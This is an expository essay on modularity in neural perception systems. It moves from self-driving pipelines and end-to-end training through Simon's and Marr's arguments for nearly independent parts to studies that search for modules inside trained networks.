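# Modularity and incremental change in learned perception systems

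## What a module is in a perception system

A perception system turns camera images and other sensor data into descriptions of the world, such as where the road runs, how far away the next car is, and whether the shape at the kerb is a person. Animals and robots both have perception systems, and those in driverless cars are among the most elaborate that engineers have built. Most artificial perception systems now rely on neural networks, which learn their rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them.

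A module is a part of a system whose components interact much more strongly with each other than with the rest of the system. The vision scientist David Marr argued that a large computation should be split into parts that are as independent as the task allows, because otherwise a small change in one place forces changes in many others. He called this the principle of modular design. No designer draws a trained network's internal boundaries, so it is not obvious whether the principle applies to one or what following it would look like.

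### One image through a pipeline

Take a single frame from a camera behind a car's windscreen, with a cyclist ahead and to the right. A traditional driving system handles the frame in stages. *Rethinking Pseudo-LiDAR Representation* (2020) sets out the early stages of one such pipeline, which takes its name from lidar, the laser scanner whose output it imitates. One network estimates a depth *d* for every pixel. Another draws rectangles around likely objects in the flat image. Plain geometry then turns each pixel inside a rectangle, at column *u* and row *v*, into a point in space:

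z = d,  x = (u − Cx) · z / f,  y = (v − Cy) · z / f

Here (Cx, Cy) is the centre of the image and *f* is the focal length of the camera in pixels. Suppose *f* is 1,000 pixels and the cyclist appears 200 pixels right of centre at a depth of 20 metres. By the formula, the cyclist is 200 × 20 / 1,000 = 4 metres to the right. A final network detects objects in three dimensions from the cloud of points that the formula produces.

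Tracking comes next. If the tracker matches this cyclist with one that the detector placed 20.5 metres away a tenth of a second earlier, the gap is closing at 5 metres per second. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which a prediction stage extends such motions several seconds into the future, a planner chooses a safe and comfortable trajectory, and a control layer converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

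An interface is what one module passes to another, such as a depth map, a list of boxes, or a trajectory. The model that supplies the input is upstream, and the model that receives it is downstream. An interface shields the downstream model from changes in how its input is produced. Engineers can rebuild the depth network from scratch, and if the depth map comes out the same, nothing after it changes. An interface also discards information. A detector typically outputs a box and a class label and drops the rest of the scene, as Kapse notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026). If a cyclist is looking over one shoulder, about to turn, a box labeled "cyclist" doesn't show that, and the planner cannot recover it.

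Errors do get through. Let the depth network overestimate by a tenth in this one frame, giving 22 metres. The sideways position shifts from 4 metres to 4.4. The speed comes out much worse: from 20.5 metres to 22 metres in a tenth of a second is a cyclist receding at 15 metres per second, when the real one is approaching at 5. (Practical trackers combine many frames, partly to damp this sort of jump.)

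### The same image through one network

A neural network consists of units, loosely called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum to produce its activation. The activations change from image to image, while the weights stay fixed as the network runs.

Training sets the weights. The network processes an example, and a formula scores how far its output lies from the desired one. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast that error would rise if the weight went up slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step the other way:

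new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

The backpropagation algorithm computes all the gradients in one backward pass from the output, and the cycle repeats over many examples. Retraining repeats this procedure on new data, starting from either the existing weights or newly initialized ones.

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a steering network built at NVIDIA, with 9 layers and about 250,000 adjustable numbers. The network takes a camera frame as input and outputs 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the turn the car should make. The team trained it on footage from human drivers, about 72 hours of which they had collected by March 2016, and scored it only on the squared difference between its steering and the desired steering. Although nobody labelled the edges of roads, the network learned something like a road detector.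 When the team plotted the activations of the first two layers, the outline of the road was plainly visible for a picture of an unpaved road, while a picture of forest with no road produced mostly noise. The designers had intended the early layers to extract features and the last ones to steer, but after training all the layers together, they could find no "clean break" between the two functions.

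Four years later, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) defended this lack of internal boundaries in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*. They argued that hand-designed interfaces often fail to carry everything the next stage needs. They also described what maintaining such a system involves. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017, the group collected training data on the closed course during a rainy spell. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it stopped keeping to its lane after the organisers changed the fences and banners around the track. With no separate component for fences and banners to adjust, the group gathered new footage and retrained PilotNet on the spot, which worked.

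Adjusting all parts of a system together to reduce the error of the final output is called end-to-end training. The term describes how the weights get their values, and a system trained this way may or may not have separate parts. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count a system as end-to-end when its structures are "learned, optimized, or coupled through the planning objective", regardless of how many it has. For example, UniAD, a research system from 2023, has distinct components for perception, prediction and planning. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes how learned vectors called queries link these components so that joint training can adjust them all.

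Companies fall at different points along this range. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla replaced its whole driving stack with one network in 2024, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) puts Wayve and Waabi in the same group. The robotaxi operator Waymo mixes the two designs. Components of its model exchange embeddings, which are long vectors of numbers with no fixed human meaning, and training signals pass through the whole model. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model also produces explicit objects and road elements, which the company uses for safety checks while the car is driving. A Waymo executive, whose company competes with firms that favor pure end-to-end systems, told Axios that such systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale.

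### Near decomposability in numbers

"Much stronger" in the definition of a module can be made exact. The example here has four parts, A, B, C and D, in two pairs. Each entry below gives one part's influence on another, which is the fraction of a change in the row's part that appears in the column's part one step later. A step might be a moment of processing or a round of redesign in which engineers adjust each part to suit its neighbours.

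| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **B** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **C** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **D** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |

If A changes by one unit, then after one step B has moved by 0.5, and C and D by 0.01 each. The change at the second step is the sum over all two-link routes from A, where each route contributes the product of its two influences. C receives 0.5 × 0.01 through B and 0.01 × 0.5 through D, for a total of 0.01. A gets back 0.25 through B and a very small amount through C and D. The next table shows these figures, followed by the results when the influence between pairs is raised from 0.01 to 0.3.

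| Influence between pairs | Step | A | B | C | D | Share landing in C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.2502 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |

With weak links, the disturbance stays almost entirely within A and B and dies away. The total falls from 1 to 0.52 to 0.27, and C and D together receive only about 0.08 of the original change over all later steps. Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact weakly but not negligibly, as they do here. A and B do eventually affect C and D, but only through their sum, since both act on C and D with the same weight of 0.01.

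With links of 0.3 between them, the pairs no longer act as separate modules. Half of the disturbance reaches the other pair immediately. The total grows by a tenth at every step, from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21, so each round of adjustments requires a larger one. A's strongest link is still to B, at 0.5 compared with 0.3, so a diagram of only the strongest links would look the same as before.

The driving pipeline is harder to classify than its separate boxes suggest. In the formula for *x*, a one per cent change in depth changes the cyclist's calculated sideways position by one per cent, an influence of 1, far above 0.01. But a change inside the depth network that leaves the depth map the same has no effect downstream, so the later stages depend strongly on what the network outputs but not on how it works. At run time, influence goes only from the camera towards the wheels. End-to-end training adds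 a path back, because the planner's error changes the depth network's weights.

### Separate training, separate wiring, separate jobs

People call a network modular for at least three reasons, and a system can have any one of the properties without the others.

Separate training is the easiest to recognise. In the original pseudo-LiDAR pipeline, engineers first train the depth network to estimate depth at every pixel. They then fix its weights and train the detector on its output. *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2020) keeps both networks but joins them with a conversion layer through which gradients can pass, so that errors in the final boxes also adjust the depth estimates. This is meant to correct a mismatch, because the depth network treats all pixels alike when trained alone, while the detector depends on accurate points on or near the surfaces of objects.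 The joint version still divides the labour between a depth estimator and a detector, but no longer trains them separately. Networks can also be trained separately without dividing the labour. If engineers train two copies of one detector on the same images from different random starting weights, the two networks do identical jobs and have no connections between them.

Structural modularity means that connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them. Functional modularity means that the parts perform separate functions, so damage can disable one function and spare another. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) makes the same distinction between methods that look for modules in the weights and methods that look for them in the activations.

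Sparse wiring between groups of neurons does not guarantee that the groups will do separate jobs. Béna and Goodman (2025) tested this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, using a small network of two groups with 25 neurons each. Each group received an image of one handwritten digit and had to recognise it. The task was well suited to dividing the labour, because each group needed only roughly one bit from the other, enough to tell whether the two digits were both odd or both even, or one of each. They measured structural modularity with a standard score, Q, which for this design equals (1 − p) / 2(1 + p), where *p* is the fraction of possible connections between the groups that exist. Q reaches its maximum of 0.5 when there are no connections. Even with Q above 0.4, when fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections existed, the groups specialised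 only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections remained. A result from such a small network is little evidence of how often large networks behave this way.

Two tasks can use separate directions in a network's activity even when neither has its own neuron. Suppose that two neurons have activations *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, where *a* matters only for one task and *b* only for another. Silencing either neuron harms both tasks. But the average of the two activations is *a*, and half their difference is *b*. Subtracting the average from both activations removes *a* but leaves *b*, so the first task fails and the second still works. A set of such directions spans a subspace, which may involve thousands of neurons.

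Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this arrangement in trained networks. They tested for double dissociation, which neuroscientists take from the study of brain injuries: damage to part A must impair only function A, and damage to part B only function B. Both results are needed because a single selective loss might only mean that one function is more fragile. In one type of network, trained on 11 small cognitive tasks, they compared responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with judging which of two stimuli was stronger. Removing chosen neurons scored 0.00 on an index that compares selective damage with collateral damage. Removing chosen subspaces scored up to 0.47, a separation that no grouping of that network's neurons could have produced. In another type of network, whose neurons were divided by task, removing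 neurons scored 0.59. The search for subspaces was designed to find a separation, which would be a concern if the only evidence were a pattern in the activity, but the team also removed the subspaces and measured which tasks were impaired.

### Inspecting, replacing and adding parts

The practical argument for modules is that they make a system easier to debug and let engineers improve or replace components individually. Nebot and Berrio Perez credit the classical pipeline with these advantages, and Kapse likewise holds that engineers can update one module without extensive changes elsewhere.

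Inspecting a module means checking its output separately from the rest of the system. If a car brakes too late, an engineer can compare the depth map with laser measurements to see whether the fault began there. This requires both separate modules and an interface between them that people can read. A vector of several hundred numbers may separate two modules as cleanly as a depth map does, but still be of little use to someone looking for the fault.

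Replacing a part means swapping in a better one and leaving the others unchanged. *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR* calls this "plug-and-play" modularity and treats it as a key advantage of the original pipeline, which can incorporate any advance in depth estimation. The swap is possible because the depth estimator and the detector are separate components, but the detector may not work as well with the new depth maps, because it was trained on the old ones and adapted to their errors.

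Adding a part means giving the system a new ability, such as recognising a temporary road sign, without harming its existing ones. In a single network, training for the new ability can overwrite old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A separate sign detector avoids this, but each added module needs its own interfaces, and these accumulate. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an early period when the industry had one module for detecting pedestrians, another for tracking cars and another for traffic lights. Waymo calls the result "modular spaghetti", agile at first but unmaintainable at scale, and has since moved to fewer, larger models.

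## The argument that nearly independent parts are easier to improve

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses a story about two watchmakers to argue for building things out of nearly independent parts. Simon, an economist who also helped found artificial intelligence, wanted to explain why so many complex things, from companies to living cells, consist of parts that have parts of their own.

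### Two watchmakers

Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. When he answers a call, he loses only his work on the current subassembly, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

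Let *p* be the chance that the phone rings while a watchmaker is adding a part. To put *k* parts together he must first put *k* − 1 together and then add one more without a call, which works with probability 1 − *p*. If a call comes, he goes back to nothing. Writing S(*k*) for the average number of additions he needs,

S(k) = (S(k − 1) + 1) / (1 − p), starting from S(0) = 0

For *n* parts this works out as

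S(n) = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

Suppose a call interrupts one addition in a hundred. Tempus, who needs 1,000 additions in a row, makes about 2,316,000 for each watch he finishes. Hora needs only ten in a row, which takes him 10.57 additions on average. He has to do this 111 times (for 100 small subassemblies, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), so he makes about 1,174 additions per watch. At one addition every ten seconds, day and night, Hora would finish a watch in a little over three hours and Tempus in about nine months.

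Simon put Hora's advantage at about 4,000 to one, but these totals give a ratio of about 1,970. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, teaching notes for an MIT computer systems course, traces the error to the last of three ratios that Simon multiplied. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for Tempus's one. Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. Tempus also loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption on average, against 5 for Hora, which is a ratio of 20. Each figure is about right, but since Simon was multiplying by the number of attempts, the last ratio should have compared the average length of all attempts, including the successful ones. Nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten additions, so his average attempt takes 9.6 additions, and the ratio should be about 10.

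The factor of two hardly matters to the moral. The interruption rate matters a great deal.

| Chance of a call per addition | Additions per watch, Tempus | Additions per watch, Hora | Tempus ÷ Hora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 |

If the phone never rings, Hora is the slower of the two, because joining subassemblies takes him 110 extra additions. He remains slower as long as calls interrupt fewer than about one addition in 5,000. Building in modules therefore saves work only if disruptions are common enough to make up for the extra additions.

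The parable is also only about building a watch, not altering one. Subassemblies help Hora because they stay intact while he is busy elsewhere, and Simon concluded that complex systems arise much faster where stable intermediate forms exist. Saltzer warns his students against reading this as advice to start every design with a hierarchy. A designer may have to choose among thousands of plausible but wrong ways to divide a system, and a bad choice can rule out a function that the system needs. Hora doesn't face this choice because the parable assumes a watch that divides into groups of ten.

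### A safe that clicks

Simon's second example is closer to the problem of improving something. A safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who has to set all ten dials before trying the door faces 100¹⁰ combinations, and on average will try half of them, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one, at about 50 tries each, and open the door after about 500 tries.

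The clicks help so much because each one depends on a single dial. If the dials worked in pairs, and a pair clicked only when both its dials were right, the burglar would have to search 10,000 combinations for each pair. That takes about 25,000 tries for the five pairs, fifty times as many as before but still easy compared with the silent safe. So partial independence already buys most of the saving. (Simon thought the example might exaggerate, because it treats every combination as equally likely.)

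In the driving pipeline, comparing the depth map with laser measurements serves the same purpose as a click from the safe. An engineer can use it to check whether the depth network is right, whatever state the tracker and the planner are in. An engineer who can only watch how the whole car drives is closer to the burglar with the silent safe, although driving can improve by degrees, while a safe door is either open or shut.

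### Marr's principle of modular design

Twenty years after Simon's paper, Marr applied similar reasoning to sight in *Vision* (1982). He argued for the principle of modular design on practical grounds, because an engineer can hardly improve one part of a non-modular system without making many compensating changes elsewhere at the same time.

The safe example shows how much dependence between parts can lengthen a search. Suppose an improvement to one part works only if three other parts change to suit it, and each of the four parts has 100 possible versions, one of which is right. Finding the right versions takes about 200 tries on average if each part can be tested alone, but about 50 million if all four must be right at once.

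Marr claimed that the difficulty is the same "whether by a human designer or in the course of natural evolution". Extending the claim to evolution is bold, because an engineer can plan four changes together and natural selection cannot. Whether the principle holds for evolution is a separate dispute. Marr needed the extension to justify expecting modules in the human visual system, which nobody designed.

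The principle allows weak interactions between modules, since the organisation need only be modular "to a first approximation". Simon had already described how such a system behaves, using a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in each room will reach nearly the same temperature within hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. An engineer can therefore study each room separately over the first few hours. Over days the rooms do affect each other, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. If visual processes were similarly weakly linked, a scientist could study each one separately over short periods and would need only a summary of the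 others over longer ones.

### Depth from random dots

Marr's best evidence that human vision has modules came from the vision researcher Bela Julesz and concerns stereo vision, the sense of depth that comes from having two eyes. A thumb held up in front of a wall seems to jump sideways when the viewer closes first one eye and then the other. This difference in position between the two images is called disparity, and it grows as the thumb gets closer. Before the brain can measure disparity, it must match points in the left image with points in the right.

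One way to do this is to recognize objects first. The brain might identify an oak tree in each image, find the trunk in both, then the lowest branch on the right, and continue down to details fine enough to measure. Such top-down schemes, in which knowledge of objects guides the analysis of the image, were popular in computer vision in the 1960s and early 1970s. If stereo vision worked that way, we would have to understand recognition before we could understand stereo vision.

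Julesz made pairs of images that contained nothing a viewer might recognise. He had a computer fill the cells of a grid with black or white at random, copy the grid, and shift a square patch in the middle of the copy slightly to one side. Each image alone looks like noise, with no visible outline of the patch. When a viewer looks at both, one with each eye, a square appears to float above the background.

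Marr concluded that disparity alone can produce the sensation of depth, and that any top-down contribution must be very limited, though he thought there probably was a little. His general rule was that if experimenters can isolate a process and it still works well, it cannot depend on complicated exchanges with the rest of vision. He found other candidates, including the perception of shape from movement alone. Wallach and O'Connell had shown in 1953 that people watching the shadow of a bent wire see the wire's three-dimensional shape as soon as it turns. The process fails with a smooth solid object because it relies on each point of the shadow always coming from the same part of the object. This is true of a wire, but the outline of a solid object comes from different parts of its surface as it turns.

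The stereogram is strong evidence that viewers can see depth from disparity without first recognising an object such as an oak tree, and anyone with normal stereo vision can confirm the result in seconds. Closing one eye removes disparity, but the viewer can still recognise an oak. Together, these results resemble a double dissociation, except that closing an eye removes an input rather than damaging a part of the system, as a true double dissociation would require.

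But a process that can run alone may still interact heavily with others when they have relevant information. Julesz's images contain nothing for those other processes to use, so the experiment cannot show what they do in an ordinary scene. Testing Marr's claim about improvement would also require altering the stereo process and checking whether the rest of vision still worked, which no one did in these experiments. Marr used evidence that scientists can study a part separately to support a principle about changing parts separately, a step that requires several further assumptions.

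### What the argument takes for granted

One assumption is that the parts keep their function in isolation, which researchers have to test for each part. Showing this for human stereo vision doesn't show it for shading or texture, or for a network that estimates depth from one camera.

The argument also depends on engineers being able to trace a fault in the whole system to one of its parts. This is another empirical assumption, and it can be false even for a system with clean boundaries. Suppose a depth network overestimates every distance by ten per cent, and engineers have tuned the planner to compensate, so the car stops in the right place. Tests on the depth network alone will show the error, but correcting it makes the car brake too early because the planner still compensates for it. The system diagram doesn't show that the planner was tuned to the depth network's error.

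The argument also assumes that whoever improves a system changes one part at a time. This is true of a team responsible for a single component, but in end-to-end training, gradient descent adjusts all the weights at every step. Training therefore routinely makes the simultaneous, compensating changes that Marr thought so hard to arrange. The need for such changes becomes a problem again when engineers want to change one part of the finished network and keep the rest as it is.

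If parts affect each other strongly, a change to one will disturb the others. This central claim follows from arithmetic, as in the earlier example of four parts in two pairs, and needs no experiment. Measurements are needed to tell whether the links in a given system are closer to that example's 0.01 or to its 0.3, and whether improving a part by its own measure improves the whole. There are cases in machine learning where it does not.

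### Feedback from later stages

Marr held that top-down information is sometimes necessary but of secondary importance in early vision. Later evidence, which his student and later colleague Shimon Ullman reviewed in a foreword to the 2010 edition of *Vision*, has weakened this view. Single-neuron recordings and brain imaging both suggest that V1, the first visual area of the cortex, is less autonomous than Marr supposed. Signals from higher areas appear to significantly affect what V1 computes.

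Marr had a partial answer. He reproduced a well-known picture by R. C. James, in which scattered black patches become recognisable as a Dalmatian once the viewer knows what to look for, and he accepted that such images involve more complex factors. He then set them aside, which was a reasonable way to begin a research programme but excluded the cases most likely to count against his view.

The better defence is near decomposability, which allows feedback between parts if it is weak or slow. V1 is nearly independent over short periods, like a room in Simon's building, if it finishes most of its processing before signals return from higher areas, or if those signals only slightly adjust the result. It is not nearly independent if the signals change the result substantially and at once. The phrase "significant effects" in Ullman's foreword could describe either case, because the foreword gives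 no sizes or timings. The foreword is therefore evidence against complete autonomy, which Marr had never claimed, but it doesn't settle whether V1 is nearly independent.

Feedback is a greater threat to the view of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Modularity of Mind* appeared a year after Marr's. The central feature of Fodor's modules is information encapsulation, meaning that a module cannot use what the rest of the mind knows or believes. Visual illusions are the standard example. Two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Fodor's claim is about what information a process can use while it runs, whereas Marr's is about what happens to the rest of the system when someone changes a part. A detector that receives only a depth map is encapsulated from everything else in the car, yet it may fail as soon as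 engineers replace the depth network whose errors it has adapted to. Cognitive scientists have often confused such meanings of modularity. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, review more than two decades of intense debate and find that some of the arguments are against positions that defenders of modularity had abandoned or never held.

### Depth cues that need each other

Stereo vision, movement, shading, texture and outlines all carry information about depth. On Marr's account nearly separate processes decode them. Geometry alone shows that the separation cannot be complete. For a small difference in depth, disparity is roughly

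disparity = (distance between the eyes × difference in depth) / (viewing distance)²

with the disparity in radians. Take eyes 6.5 centimetres apart and a step 5 centimetres deep, seen from 1 metre away. The disparity is about 0.003 radians, or a fifth of a degree. If the viewer wrongly took the step to be 2 metres away, the same disparity would imply a depth of about 20 centimetres. The stereo process therefore needs to know the viewing distance, and disparity in a small patch of the image does not supply it. The angle between the two eyes might, or a familiar object nearby.

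Stereo vision can give the wrong distance even when it matches the two eyes' images easily. Marr's example is a smooth round lamppost. Each eye sees a sharp edge on either side of the post, and the stereo process matches these edges without difficulty. But because the post is curved, the left eye's edge and the right eye's edge are different lines on its surface, so the calculated distance is wrong. To correct the error, the visual system would need another cue that the post is round.

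Marr's division of stereo vision into two steps weakens the objection. The difficult step, matching the images, does not require the viewing distance. The second step, turning disparities into depths, is easy trigonometry and needs little more than a single number from outside. Dependence through such a narrow interface is consistent with the principle. The lamppost is harder to reconcile with it, because the matching meets the criteria for a correct match and still passes the wrong input to the next step, and a better matching process would make the same mistake.

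### Was Marr wrong about what vision is for?

*Simplicity, Cognition and Adaptation* (1994) describes other critics who thought Marr's basic way of studying vision was mistaken, not only his account of particular mechanisms. In *Marr's Computational Theory of Vision*, Kitcher (1988) asked what vision would have to be like for Marr's project to succeed. She and others objected that the project depends on optimising assumptions, because Marr worked out what a good solution to a visual problem would be and expected to find the brain using it. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had criticised the same habit in evolutionary biology, where they thought researchers too readily treated each feature of an organism as the best answer to some problem.

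Kitcher's objection weakens only one of Marr's two arguments for modules. If Marr reasons that humans probably have a modular visual system because one would be easier to improve, he is assuming that evolution found the convenient arrangement, and the objection applies. It does not apply to his argument from the stereograms, because people see the floating square whether or not their visual systems are well designed. Engineers can also accept the principle as advice without believing anything about how eyes and brains evolved.

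Edelman (2012), in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, admires Marr's method but rejects his account of what vision produces. In Marr's theory, vision builds a description of the shapes and positions of objects in three dimensions, which the rest of the mind can use. Edelman replies that natural scenes have no single correct description, since what counts as an object depends on the viewer. When people mark up the objects in a photograph, each person produces a different description. A perfect three-dimensional replica would also be of little immediate use, because something would still have to interpret it. Someone with a complete list of the objects in a room would still have to work out which of them could be used to swat a fly. Edelman thinks vision instead picks out the opportunities for action that matter to a particular animal with particular goals.

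If Edelman is right, Marr chose the wrong interface. That is a serious objection, but it does not refute the principle that nearly independent parts are easier to improve. A system that pursues many goals with "a variety of representations and computational processes", as Edelman recommends, might have more modules than Marr's. The objection does show that the benefit of modularity depends heavily on where the system is divided, which was Saltzer's worry about hierarchies. Edelman added that none of the computer vision methods that worked in 2012 tried to reconstruct the scene before recognition. That later changed, at least in driving, where the pseudo-LiDAR pipeline builds a point cloud before it detects objects in three dimensions.

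Edelman also denies that any brain area is purely visual. He cites a review by Michael Anderson of 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven domains, including vision, language, emotion and mathematics. A typical region of the cortex was active during tasks from nine of them. This is good evidence against a map of the brain with one function per region, but weaker evidence against functional modularity. A region contains a great many neurons, and imaging that shows it is active in two tasks doesn't show whether the same neurons are responsible. Even if they are, the tasks may use different directions in their joint activity, as in the earlier example of two neurons with activations *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to disable one function and check whether the other is affected.

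### The argument in 2026

Researchers still argue for modules, and now direct the argument at large neural networks. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, proposes a system with a specialist network for each kind of input, such as images, sound and text. The specialists convert their inputs into vectors in one shared space, and a controller selects which specialists to use. Luthra's reasons are close to Marr's. Engineers could train and inspect each module independently, a failure in one would not destabilise the rest, and engineers could add a new ability by adding a module, without retraining the whole network.

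Unlike Marr, Luthra treats feedback as a central feature of the brain and a model for engineers. She cites a 2010 finding by Alink and colleagues that V1 responds less to predictable stimuli, and her design includes loops that carry predictions from later modules back to earlier ones. For instance, a module that predicts speech in a certain language would bias how the audio module interprets a noisy recording. This feedback could well make perception more robust, but it also lets modules disturb one another, as does the shared space, because every specialist has to produce vectors that the rest can use. Luthra does not say how weak these links must be for her claims about independent repair to hold.

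The paper's experiment uses a language model, Mistral-7B, rather than a perception system. Luthra gave the model 200 short text prompts, in groups of 50 on vision, language, reasoning and combinations of the senses, and recorded the activity at one of its middle layers. She then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a pattern of activity using a few active features from a larger set. One version used a single autoencoder with 1,024 features for all the prompts. The modular version used four autoencoders with 256 features each, one for each group, and Luthra assigned prompts to them using hand-made labels.

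Luthra mainly measured how consistently prompts from the same group activated the same features. For two prompts, this is the number of features active for both divided by the number active for either. The average rose from 55.7 per cent with the single autoencoder to 71.1 per cent with the four. But the four were also smaller, and an autoencoder with fewer features may reuse them more often whether or not it specialises. Luthra trained a single autoencoder with 256 features as a control, and she states in the main text that the gain holds at matched size. However, she reports in the appendix that she did not measure consistency for that control, so she lacks the comparison needed to support this claim. She also trained each small autoencoder on only 50 prompts and tested it on the same 50.

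Other results suggest little separation. Only 6.2 per cent of the leading features were exclusive to one group of prompts, compared with about 5 per cent when Luthra assigned prompts at random. She presents the study as a diagnostic of one element of her design and acknowledges that the specialist networks, the controller and the feedback loops remain untested. She also did not change one autoencoder and measure the effect on a system that used all four.

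## Looking for modules inside trained networks

To find out whether a trained network contains modules, researchers have to propose a division and then test it. They can group neurons by their connections, pick out the weights that a task needs, disable neurons and see what fails, or look for separate directions in the activity. Each method searches so many possible divisions that it can easily turn up something that looks like a module. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on what each team compared its result with.

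### Clustering the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, examined only the weights, without running the networks on any images. They drew each network as a graph. Every neuron is a point, and the line between two neurons in adjacent layers has a strength equal to the size of the weight between them, ignoring its sign. (For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each point stands for a whole filter.) An algorithm then divided the points into 12 groups, looking for a division with a low normalised cut, or n-cut:

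n-cut = sum over all groups of (strength of lines leaving the group) / (strength of lines at each of its neurons, added up)

In the earlier example of four parts in two pairs, with links of 0.01 between the pairs, the lines leaving each pair add up to 0.04 and the lines at its two parts add up to 1.04. The n-cut is 2 × 0.04 / 1.04, or about 0.08. With links of 0.3, it rises to 1.09. Grouping A with C and B with D in the weakly linked version gives 1.96, so a bad division scores badly even if a good one exists.

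Uneven weights can produce a low n-cut even in a network without modules. To allow for this, the team shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network, and repeated the process 50 times. They then checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions.

Small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothes usually passed this test if they were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. Mid-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, mostly failed unless the team used dropout and pruned most of the weights. The team also tested six larger classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions.

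Shuffling does not catch every false positive. Some networks had an n-cut close to zero because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. A group with no outgoing connections adds nothing to the n-cut, even if it contributes little to the network's output. The team retrained those networks until the problem went away.

### Disabling the clusters

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such clusters have distinct functions. They disabled the neurons in one layer that belonged to one cluster, measured how far accuracy fell, and compared this with the effect of disabling each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They needed the comparison because almost any large group of neurons would look important without it.

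An unusually large number of clusters were important. The typical cluster was more important than a random group in VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In ResNet18, another ImageNet classifier, the typical cluster was slightly less important than a random group, although some clusters were still unusually important.

Disabling a cluster tended to spread the damage more evenly over the classes than disabling random neurons did, so the clusters did not specialize in particular classes. However, when Hod and colleagues generated images to excite a whole cluster at once, they usually succeeded better with real clusters than with random ones. Both results would make sense if a cluster handles visual features that many classes share. They are still well short of a double dissociation, since a cluster can be important simply because a lot of information passes through it.

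### Learning which weights a function needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, chose a function and searched for the weights that perform it. Their method leaves a trained network's weights unchanged and uses examples of one task to learn which weights to keep. Each weight starts with a 90 per cent probability of being kept. The procedure draws random patterns of kept and removed weights, measures the error on the task, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent, with a penalty that pushes them down. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability ends above one half and removes the rest. It doesn't rescale any weights, because rescaling could give the network a function it didn't have before.

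One test used a network trained to do two additions, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Using only the weights in the first addition's mask, the network got every first sum right and 1 per cent of the second sums, the rate expected from guessing. The team then inverted the mask, removing exactly the weights that the first addition needed. Accuracy on the first sum fell to 20 per cent, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94 per cent. Inverting the second addition's mask gave 21 per cent on the second sum and 92 per cent on the first.

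This is a double dissociation, but an odd sort of modularity, because the network had learned addition twice. An engineer could change one adder with little effect on the other, but would have to correct any fault in the method of addition in both. When Csordás and colleagues instead trained a network to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. They concluded that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were.

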